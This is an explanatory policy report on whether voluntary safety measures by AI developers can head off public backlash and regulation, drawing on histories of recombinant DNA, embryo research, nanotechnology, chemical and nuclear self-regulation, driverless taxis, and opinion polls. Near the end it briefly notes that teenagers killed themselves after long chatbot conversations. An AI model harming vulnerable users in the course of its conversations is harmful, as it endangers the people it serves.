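American voters were much less tolerant of self-regulation in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. They preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Both studies asked who should make the rules, but neither tested whether telling participants that companies had already acted would change their answers. They therefore cannot show whether voluntary safety measures would reduce demand for a law.

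AI companies would first have to make their promises credible, since few Americans in the Verasight poll trusted the motives behind rules drafted by the industry. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used only public information to score 16 companies on 30 measures of whether they had kept their promises to the US government. A company could not earn credit for a promise it had kept without publishing evidence. Lawmakers and voters also have only public information to judge by.

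### The pause in genetic engineering

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause cancer in rodents. According to Eichenwald and colleagues, the biologist Robert Pollack was horrified when one of Berg's students described the plan, and the argument that followed spread to biologists around the world.

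In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. Most complied. In February 1975 biologists meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California recommended that scientists continue to avoid the most dangerous experiments and carry out the others under strict precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this advice into official guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines required better containment for riskier experiments and prohibited deliberately releasing the organisms outdoors. They applied only to laboratories that received federal money.

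Demand for a law rose after Asilomar, which is evidence against the idea that restraint alone prevents legislation. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported that the scientists left the meeting believing they had calmed the public, but newspapers that had barely covered the subject then filled with frightening headlines. Senator Edward Kennedy held a hearing two months later. Members of Congress eventually introduced sixteen bills, and many people considered a law inevitable. This looks like the warning effect on a national scale, although the public was also learning about a powerful new technique for the first time.

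Local governments acted sooner than Congress. On the day the NIH announced its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both universities agreed to suspend the riskier work while a board of eight citizens studied it. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the board met twice a week through the autumn and heard scientists defend their plans in public. In February 1977 the city passed an ordinance that allowed the research but required regular inspections and a local biohazards committee in addition to the federal guidelines.

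The bills in Congress were less of a threat to research than their number suggests. Most would have extended the NIH guidelines to private companies, and hardly anybody proposed different safety standards. The voluntary rules had already settled most of what a law would contain. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported that scientists worried instead that federal legislation would leave states and cities free to impose harsher limits or ban the research entirely.

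By spring 1977 scientists also had evidence that the danger was smaller than they had thought. They had added many different genes to bacteria, and the altered bacteria were usually weaker than ordinary ones and struggled to survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, who had been one of the more cautious biologists, argued for looser rules in a letter to the NIH director that April. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, this led 137 scientists at a June conference to sign a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill. Kennedy stopped supporting the bill that autumn.

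Evidence and lobbying are hard to separate here, because the scientists used the evidence to lobby. But the evidence alone did not end the push for legislation. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported in June 1978 that bills to cover private industry were still before both houses. They failed partly because Congress was divided, as the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains. Some members wanted strong penalties, while others trusted scientists or preferred to leave regulation to local governments.

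Restraint probably helped in less direct ways. Members of Congress who opposed a law could point to the system already in place. Restraint also let the research continue, because the guidelines stopped only the most worrying experiments and allowed the rest under containment. The permitted experiments produced the reassuring evidence. British shale gas companies had no opportunity to gather such evidence under the 2019 moratorium.

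The rules also loosened quickly. Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* describes a "long struggle" to revise them, but it ended in December 1978, two and a half years after he issued them as NIH director. By the mid-1980s the NIH had dropped most of the restrictions. American nuclear companies waited 45 years for a comparable reform. Fredrickson needed the health secretary's approval but not a vote in Congress, and no accident had made the change look reckless. Americans with diabetes could buy insulin made by modified bacteria in 1982, so any delay the pause caused to the first medicines was short.

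This success did not extend to farming. The experiments had settled whether laboratory bacteria would cause an epidemic, but they provided little evidence about releasing modified organisms in a field. When the NIH approved the first outdoor test of frost-resisting bacteria in 1983, Jeremy Rifkin's organisation sued, and a federal judge stopped the test because the NIH had not properly studied its environmental effects. Rifkin's supporters had already protested against recombinant DNA at the National Academy of Sciences in 1977. Neither the scientists' restraint nor Monsanto's later request for regulation won over such opponents.

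### A law that let embryo research continue

British scientists instead achieved a similar result by obtaining a law. The first baby conceived outside the body was born in England in 1978. Doctors and biologists then wanted to study human embryos in the laboratory, but many people thought this was wrong at any stage of development. In 1982 the government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend a policy.

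The Warnock report of 1984 proposed a statutory body to license fertility clinics and embryo research. It also proposed making it a crime to keep a research embryo alive for more than 14 days. At about that age an embryo starts to form the structure from which the body develops and can no longer split into twins. The limit was a compromise that three of the committee's 16 members did not support, because they opposed all embryo research.

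In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research. Opponents defeated it only by using up the time available for debate. Later that year the Medical Research Council and the professional body for obstetricians set up a voluntary authority, which inspected clinics and approved research under rules much like Warnock's. In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began issuing licences in 1991.

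Five years of voluntary licensing may have persuaded some members of Parliament that scientists would respect a limit. But scientists and patients had also campaigned hard, and an election had changed the membership of the Commons. Days before the 1990 vote, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested for inherited disease, which gave families a reason to defend the research. This was new evidence of the research's benefits, whereas the new evidence in the American debate over recombinant DNA had concerned safety.

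Parliament later widened what the Act allowed instead of using it to stop the research. In 2001 it extended the permitted purposes to stem cell research, and in 2015 it let clinics use a donor's mitochondria to prevent some inherited diseases. The 14-day limit lasted for decades, although in 2024 the regulator supported raising it to 28 days.

An early law can also be a ban. In 1990 Germany prohibited research that destroys embryos. German politicians debated the subject with Nazi medical crimes in mind, so comparing Germany with Britain does not show what a report like Warnock's would have achieved there. The United States passed no national licensing law, but every year since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. Private laboratories can still do this research, under rules that vary by state.

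### Nanotechnology and the missing backlash

Nanotechnology means making materials and devices with parts roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre across. In the early 2000s scientists and officials worried that it would meet the same public opposition as genetically modified food. The ETC Group, a campaign organisation that had opposed modified crops, demanded a moratorium on making new nanomaterials. Newspapers discussed whether tiny self-copying machines might consume the planet.

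Governments and companies tried to address the risks of nanotechnology early. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended more safety research and advised against releasing manufactured nanoparticles into the environment until more was known about them. The US government paid for studies of health risks and public attitudes alongside its main research programme. In 2007 the chemicals company DuPont and an American environmental group published a joint method for assessing the risks of new nanomaterials.

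Nanotechnology met little backlash. French protesters disrupted a series of official public meetings in 2009 and 2010, but no large consumer boycott followed, and no major economy banned the technology. Nanomaterials are now common in sunscreens, tyres and electronics. Even an apparent accident in 2006 had little effect. About 100 Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. The makers withdrew it, and investigators later found that it contained no nanoparticles.

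Early safety work may deserve some credit for the lack of a backlash against nanotechnology, but parts of it were weak. Britain asked companies to report voluntarily on the nanomaterials they were making and received only 13 submissions in two years. If voluntary safety measures were the reason there was no backlash, such a poor response should have provoked more anger than it did.

Other explanations fit at least as well. Surveys in the 2000s found that about half the public had heard nothing about nanotechnology, and people don't campaign for a law against something they haven't heard of. The word also covers many unrelated materials, so opponents had no single product to attack, and the machines that had frightened people were never built. Buyers also benefited from products such as sunscreen that leaves no white film, whereas they didn't benefit from Monsanto's soya.

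Existing chemical and product safety laws applied to nanotechnology, and the European Union has required cosmetics labels to identify nanomaterials since 2013. The labels don't seem to have caused widespread alarm. Nanotechnology therefore shows that a new technology can spread under modest rules without strong opposition, but it is poor evidence that early caution prevents it.

### No law, or a law people accept

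American biologists avoided a federal law on recombinant DNA, while British biologists got a national law on embryo research. Supporters of the protection claim sometimes cite both as the same kind of success, but the two outcomes affect companies differently. Avoiding a law saves a company the cost of complying but leaves the underlying dispute open, and an accident or a change of government can revive it. Under a law, the company has to pay for compliance every year, but a harsher restriction may be less likely.

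The model of a product that may be restricted can be used to estimate how much an early law is worth to a developer. With the earlier example values, a product is worth 6.00 if the yearly hazard of a permanent restriction is 10%, and 7.71 if it is 4%. If an early law lowered the hazard that much without delaying the launch, a developer should accept it even if it took up to 22% of yearly profit. If the law left the hazard unchanged, any cost would be a loss.

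Europe's 1990 rules for genetically modified organisms did not give shoppers the choice they wanted, which shows that an early law may not lower the hazard. The rules that lasted in Cambridge and in British embryo research dealt more directly with what had worried people. Cambridge residents got laboratory inspections that were independent of the universities, and Parliament set the point the British public wanted at which embryo research had to stop. People who thought all embryo research was wrong never accepted the result, but they could not win a majority to overturn it.

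An AI Policy Institute poll provides some evidence that rules can reduce support for banning AI facilities. It found that 57% of American voters would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% if the alternative was one under compulsory safeguards. A real law would probably reduce support for a ban by less, because people may still oppose a data centre near their home once the rules exist.

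Voluntary restraint was also easier for biologists in 1974 than it would be for AI developers. Few laboratories could do the experiments that Berg wanted to stop, and most of the American ones depended on the same federal agency for money. AI developers compete for customers and investors, and a City Journal article that favours self-regulation for AI calls the need to collaborate the biggest hurdle. Unlike a law, a voluntary scheme would not bind developers that refuse to take part, and an accident at one of them could make the public lose patience with all AI developers.

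## How one firm's accident brings rules for all

A company can lose its market because of another company's actions, as happened to Zeneca when British supermarkets stopped selling its labelled tomato purée. People often judge a whole industry by the conduct of one firm, so the firms share a reputation. Each firm therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful. But it has less reason to be careful itself, because much of the benefit of its safety spending goes to those rivals. A firm that enjoys this benefit without paying for its own safeguards is free riding.

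### Five developers with one reputation

Suppose five equal firms sell similar AI products, and an accident at any of them can bring a permanent restriction that cuts every firm's profit by 80%. Each firm adds 0.02 to the yearly hazard rate, for a total of 0.10, the same rate as in the single-developer example. A firm can spend a year on a safeguard that cuts its own contribution to 0.008. As before, each firm earns 1 a year and discounts the future at 10%. The table shows the value of one firm's product before subtracting the cost of the safeguard itself.

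| Rivals that adopt the safeguard | Value if the firm does not adopt | Value if the firm adopts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 5.66 |
| One | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Two | 6.55 | 6.22 |
| Three | 6.88 | 6.57 |
| All four | 7.26 | 6.98 |

Whatever its rivals do, a firm earns more by not adopting. All five therefore launch immediately and get 6.00 each, though each would get 6.98 if all adopted. A firm that adopts alone loses 0.34 and raises the value of each rival's product by 0.26, or about 1.02 in total, but it can't charge its rivals for that gain.

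An agreement can be worthwhile even if only some firms join. If three of the five adopt the safeguard, each of the three gets 6.22, more than if nobody does. But any of them could then raise its value to 6.55 by dropping out, so the agreement needs a way to keep its members. A penalty that cost a firm without the safeguard more than 0.34, about a third of a year's profit, would make every firm adopt regardless of what the others did. A firm that caused more than about 45% of the total hazard would gain enough from its own safeguard to adopt it even if no other firm did.

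The example is simplified in ways that understate what a firm loses by being cautious. It counts each firm's risk of restriction only from that firm's own launch, so an adopter faces no risk from its rivals' accidents during the year it spends working on the safeguard. If a restriction could arrive during that year, the lone adopter's product would be worth 5.36 instead of 5.66. The lone holdout's would be worth 7.42 instead of 7.26, because for a year no other firm would be on the market to cause an accident.

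The example also assumes that a firm that waits loses no customers to its rivals. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models this competition. Two developers race for a large prize, and one that skips safety moves faster but may cause a disaster that wipes out its gains. If skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, both developers would do better if both were careful, but carelessness spreads because careless developers win races. In this model, a disaster hurts only the developer responsible. If the developers shared a reputation, the careful one would lose the race and might then also suffer for the winner's accident.

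### Chemical companies after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984 a toxic gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, making it the deadliest industrial accident on record. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, except for people who lived within a few miles of a plant.

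Researchers can use share prices to measure how much one firm's accident hurts the others. If investors expect an accident to bring new rules or lost sales for the whole industry, the shares of firms that had nothing to do with it should fall too. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) examined 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they compared other chemical firms' share prices over five days with the prices they would have expected without the accident.

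Before Bhopal, an average accident, which injured three or four workers, lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. In the five years after Bhopal, it lowered them by about 1.1%, not much less than the 1.4% that the responsible firm typically lost over the whole period. From 1990, the loss to other firms was negligible.

The change in 1990 followed the launch of Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the industry's main American trade association adopted in October 1989. Every member had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and talking to neighbours. The codes told companies which procedures to have but set no targets for reducing pollution. Companies graded their own progress, nobody from outside had to check it, and by 2000 the association had not expelled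 any member for falling short.

King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for fixed differences between firms. They therefore advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement.

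Responsible Care seems to have protected the industry's reputation without making its members cleaner. Barnett and King attribute this mainly to communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, met local officials and improved the industry's emergency response centre, while the association spent millions on advertising. A city official who has toured a plant and heard about its risks may learn less from a later accident, and so may be less inclined to demand new rules for every plant.

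The details of the share-price results fit this explanation. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association lowered other firms' share prices by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member did. Afterwards, it lowered them slightly less. Public memories of Bhopal were also fading, but that should have softened the reaction to accidents at members and non-members alike. But the researchers did not measure the communication itself, so something else that changed at member firms could have produced the same pattern.

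Self-regulation may make companies safer without making them cleaner. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Its main estimate is that Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. That estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution pushed firms to join without affecting accidents in any other way, which is hard to check. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents. By contrast, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants of non-members.

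A company that cares about its reputation has good reason to work harder at preventing explosions than at cutting ordinary emissions, because explosions make the news and ordinary emissions usually don't. Similarly, a shared reputation may push AI developers to prevent the harms that people notice and neglect the rest.

Non-members could free ride on Responsible Care, because they benefited from the smaller share-price losses as much as members did, but the programme survived. King and Lenox found that the firms most likely to join were large, well known and focused on chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join, perhaps because membership shielded them from criticism.

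Outside checks came later and had less effect than critics had hoped. The association made certification by independent auditors compulsory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared members with non-members from 1996 to 2010 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports that its members' worker safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than that of the chemical industry overall. But members tend to be larger companies, which may be safer for other reasons.

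### Inspections by other nuclear operators

Five years before Bhopal, American nuclear companies had recognised that they shared a reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Barnett and King quote its founding chairman as saying "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

INPO sends teams that include staff from other companies to examine how each plant operates. It grades the plant and recommends changes, and executives whose plants do badly come under pressure from their peers. The plant owners' mutual insurer sells policies only to INPO members and uses the inspections in setting premiums. If these pressures fail, INPO can go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the commission its assessment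 of a plant, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Each company graded itself | Visiting inspectors, including staff from other plants |
| Cost of falling short | Embarrassment and offers of help | Higher premiums, loss of insurance or a report to the regulator |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak |

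In the five-firm example, a firm adopts the safeguard only if refusing would cost it more than about a third of a year's profit. INPO could threaten a plant owner with a far larger loss, since a closed plant earns nothing. Responsible Care could threaten its members with little, partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another. Andrew King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the more effective schemes rely on outside pressure or the threat of regulation, and often on independent checks.

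Specialists generally regard INPO as a success, but it is hard to say how much safer INPO made the plants, because the government was tightening its own rules in the same years. INPO also had an easier task than an AI equivalent would have. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had a regional monopoly and could often pass the cost of safety on to customers, whereas an AI developer that stops to fix a fault may lose its customers to a rival within weeks. INPO helped keep existing plants running, but it came too late to prevent the backlash to Three Mile Island, and American companies ordered no new plants until 2008.

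A shared reputation can also lead companies to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge in court. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), the two companies settled abruptly under pressure from other nuclear companies that wanted to avoid more bad publicity. The settlement deprived the public of evidence about what had gone wrong.

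### Insurers as regulators of AI

Trout asks whether insurance could do for AI what it helped INPO do for nuclear power. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse the worst. But insurance can also make customers less careful because somebody else will pay, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

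Financial incentives to prevent accidents have the most room for improvement when the potential damage is large, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A developer worth $5 billion that might cause $20 billion of damage has little financial reason to worry about the last $15 billion. If it has to insure against the whole amount, it pays for that risk every year through its premiums. It would not buy that much cover voluntarily, because the victims would otherwise bear the losses it could not pay.

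Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, therefore argues that insurers could make frontier AI safer only if the government stepped in, and recommends four conditions:

- The law requires developers to insure against catastrophes. Everyday faults matter less, because customers already punish those.
- A single specialised insurer covers the few leading developers. Ideally it is a mutual that they own together, so that each loses money when another has an accident.
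- Liability is clear and strict, meaning that a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not anyone proves negligence. Otherwise the insurer may find it cheaper to help its customers avoid blame than to help them avoid accidents.
- A developer may not satisfy the requirement by setting up an insurance company of its own that covers only itself.

Premiums alone may be too small to stop free riding. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year and has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing $20 billion of damage, roughly the most commercial insurers can cover. A fair premium is $40 million a year. A safeguard that cuts the chance by 60% lowers the premium to $16 million. At a 10% discount rate, the saving is worth about $240 million, less than the $340 million that a lone adopter loses in the five-firm example. The insurer would also have to inspect the developer and be willing to refuse cover.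 Refusal would be a severe penalty if the law required developers to have insurance.

The historical evidence for the proposal is mixed. A specialised insurer already covered nuclear plants against claims from the public before Three Mile Island, but the accident still happened. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better than insurers owned by outside investors. But the mutual that works with INPO began only after the accident, when every plant owner had just seen what carelessness could lead to, so fear may explain its success as much as ownership does. Insurers, like the public, can also fail to distinguish an industry's safe operations from its dangerous ones. After Bhopal, Barnett and King note, American insurers became reluctant to cover anything associated with chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public.

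Trout accepts that insurers are bad at pricing dangers nobody has thought of, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, though it is not obvious that governments or markets do better. Insurers also find it harder to reduce losses that involve criminals, and many of the worst fears about AI concern deliberate misuse.

### Cruise's crash and Waymo's growth

Driverless taxis provide the clearest case so far of an AI company losing its market after an accident while a close competitor stayed in business. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, then owned mostly by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour.

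On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the crash as a side collision and steered towards the kerb, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day, but did not mention it. They tried to play a video that showed it, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, according to a law firm Cruise later hired. California's Department of Motor Vehicles let Cruise keep operating for three weeks. On 24 October, after obtaining the full video, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the country. It later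 admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

The fine was trivial compared with the loss of the business. Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had described the dragging immediately, because the department also objected to how the cars behaved. But the timing suggests that withholding the information made the outcome worse.

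Waymo suffered some of the consequences of the crash. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco set fire to one of its cars, and the state briefly suspended its application to expand. Later that year California passed a law that lets the police issue notices to any company whose driverless car breaks a traffic rule. But Waymo kept its permits, and on 1 March 2024 the state allowed it to expand to Los Angeles. It was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week that May and more than 500,000 by November 2026. Surveys by the American Automobile Association found no lasting rise in fear of self-driving cars. In early 2023, before the crash, 68% of American drivers were afraid of them, compared with 66% a year later and 61% in 2025.

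An earlier death had a similar result. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The state suspended Uber's tests but not Waymo's, and Waymo opened a paid taxi service in the Phoenix area that December.

These cases differ from the chemical industry after Bhopal in several ways. California licenses each driverless car company separately, so officials could punish Cruise without writing a rule for everyone. Companies also have to report their crashes, which lets outsiders compare them. Cruise's offence was partly dishonesty, which gave little reason to doubt Waymo's software. Waymo may have gained from the crash, because it no longer faced its main competitor in San Francisco.

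If officials judge each firm separately, much of the free-riding problem disappears. A firm whose own accidents create the whole hazard of 0.10 is like the single developer described earlier, and it gains 0.98 from the safeguard whatever its rivals do.

Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

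Despite that record, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. An average over millions of miles could not reassure officials about this fault, especially since Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only a year earlier and most of its miles were probably on slower roads.

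Waymo's cars were still carrying passengers on city streets a week later, whereas Cruise had lost its entire driverless business. Waymo's good record may explain why California restricted only the roads where the fault had appeared. But the freeway incidents injured nobody, and Waymo by then had far more regular customers than Cruise ever did, so California might have treated it more leniently even without that record. A fatal crash that was clearly the software's fault would be a much better test of how much a good record helps.

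Makers of general AI models would find it harder to separate their reputations in this way. A driverless car carries its company's name, and officials can count its crashes per million miles. People use AI models for thousands of different tasks, and no similar public measure of serious accidents seems to exist for them. A developer with an excellent safety record would therefore struggle to prove it right after a competitor's disaster.

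## What the public and lawmakers object to in AI

Safeguards can prevent a backlash only if they address something people object to. They can reduce accidents and misuse, but many objections to AI concern lost jobs, electricity bills or the decline of human skills, which more testing would not change.

### Concern has stayed high while use has grown

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentages from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, whose latest survey reached 3,488 adults in late June 2026.

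| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2022 survey took place in December, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots became widely known over the following months, and no major AI accident occurred. This is evidence against the assumption that opposition begins with accidents, although an accident could still strengthen it. Overall concern has been steady since 2023, but among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026.

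AI use grew over the same years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports another Pew survey, of 5,119 adults in February 2026. It found that 49% used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew had changed the wording slightly. It also found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Forty percent expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be mainly negative, and 16% expected it to be mainly positive.

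British attitudes are similar. In a December 2025 YouGov poll of 1,287 adults, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from October 2026, found that half of Britons nevertheless used AI every week. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% of British adults said they deliberately limited their use, mostly because of privacy and security. This is the closest thing to a boycott, though people who limit their use are still customers.

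People may come to like AI as they use it, which would make restrictions harder to pass. The Tony Blair Institute's *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (2025) reports that 56% of those who had never used AI saw it as a risk to the economy, compared with 26% of weekly users. The difference may only mean that people who distrust AI avoid it. Young Americans use chatbots more than older Americans do, yet their concern has risen fastest.

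Opinion of AI is more favourable in much of Asia. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, a 2026 survey, an average of 51% of people across 32 countries said AI products excited them and 50% said they made them nervous. The British figures were 29% and 62%. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos polls online, so its Chinese and Indonesian samples are richer and more urban than the population. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a backlash in the United States or Britain might not spread to these markets.

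### Which objections a safeguard could answer

In June 2025, 57% of adults rated the risks of AI to society as high, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Pew asked them to explain why in their own words. This is more useful than the list of worries most polls offer, because people agree with nearly all of them. The table gives the share of that group who named each reason. The jobs figure comes from a summary by New Space Economy (2025).

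| Main reason for rating the risks as high | Share | Could a developer's safeguards help? |
|---|---|---|
| AI erodes human skills and relationships | 27% | Very little |
| It becomes harder to tell what is true | 18% | Partly |
| People may be unable to control AI | 17% | Partly |
| Criminals and others will misuse it | 11% | Yes |
| People will lose their jobs | 9% | No |

A reasonable estimate is that safety spending could address the main worry of about a quarter of the people who see high risks. The upper limit is 46%, which assumes that safeguards could fully address the concerns in the three middle rows. Two of those rows include concerns that a developer cannot resolve. A developer can mark the images its own model makes but not the output of other developers' models, and some of the answers about control were really about government, such as one man's prediction that society would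 be too slow to regulate. Counting those two rows at half their value gives about 28% of the people who see high risks, or roughly 16% of all American adults. Counting only misuse gives 11% of the people who see high risks.

The estimate is rough, because people have more than one worry and the survey behind it came a year before the incidents of summer 2026. Surveys that give people a list of worries leave a different impression. In a June 2026 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 81% of adults said AI made it hard to tell whether information was fake, 77% cited the use of personal data without consent, and 63% cited cybercrime. Developers can do something about all three. But agreeing that a harm exists is a weaker sign of opposition than bringing it up unprompted.

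Job loss is probably a more important objection than the 9% figure suggests. Pew found in June 2026 that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The British trial by Social Change Lab found that messages about job loss moved people to act. Safeguards may make this objection stronger, since an employer will replace staff sooner with a model that rarely makes mistakes. People who worry about jobs tend to want money redistributed. In May 2026 YouGov found that 47% of Britons supported a tax on work done by AI and 20% opposed it.

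Distrust of the companies is also hard to answer with better engineering. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about six in ten Americans lacked confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% lacked confidence in the government to regulate it. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons dislike the AI giants. Outside audits may help with the suspicion that companies hide faults, but not with the objection that a few companies are becoming too powerful. Expensive safety rules could worsen that concentration of power by driving out small competitors.

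### New York stops building data centres

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres in the United States when it had almost none (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year halt to environmental permits for data centres that could use 50 megawatts or more. State officials are to write new energy and environmental standards by July 2027.

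Hochul justified the order by the threat that data centres would "hike up utility bills, deplete our natural resources", according to Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026). No accident had prompted it. The law firm Linklaters reports that companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, with more than 8 gigawatts of those requests arriving in 2025. The order also had wide political support. Six weeks earlier, the legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium by 44 votes to 16 and 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. That bill set a lower threshold than the order, at 20 megawatts, and required separate electricity and water rates for data centres, according to New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez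 Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

New York's moratorium put little existing income at risk, like El Salvador's ban on metal mining. It would have applied even to the developer of the world's safest AI model, because nobody was objecting to what the models did. To avoid it, a company would have had to pay for its own power supply and grid connections, or win its neighbours' acceptance, as mining companies try to do.

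Towns had acted before the state. St Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban on new data centres in August 2025 after an undisclosed company proposed building one near the city's drinking water wells. At least a dozen states were considering moratoriums by mid-2026, according to the reporter Samuel King, but Maine's governor vetoed one that the legislature passed in April. A ban in one state mostly moves construction to another, so many states would need bans to limit how much AI the country can run.

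### Limits on chatbots for children and on fake nudes

Lawmakers have also restricted particular uses of AI, usually after people were harmed. Several teenagers killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and their families sued. California then passed a law, in force since January 2026, that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. In October 2025 senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes how a suit by Kentucky gave other states legal arguments they could copy. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had ignored safety warnings and put children at risk.

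Developers have much more influence over this objection than over electricity bills. They can check users' ages, stop a conversation about suicide and direct the user to help. A quick response also seems to earn some goodwill. In Bloomberg News' *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" after talking to Altman about a teenager's death. But that goodwill did not stop Bonta from suing OpenAI fourteen months later over a different danger.

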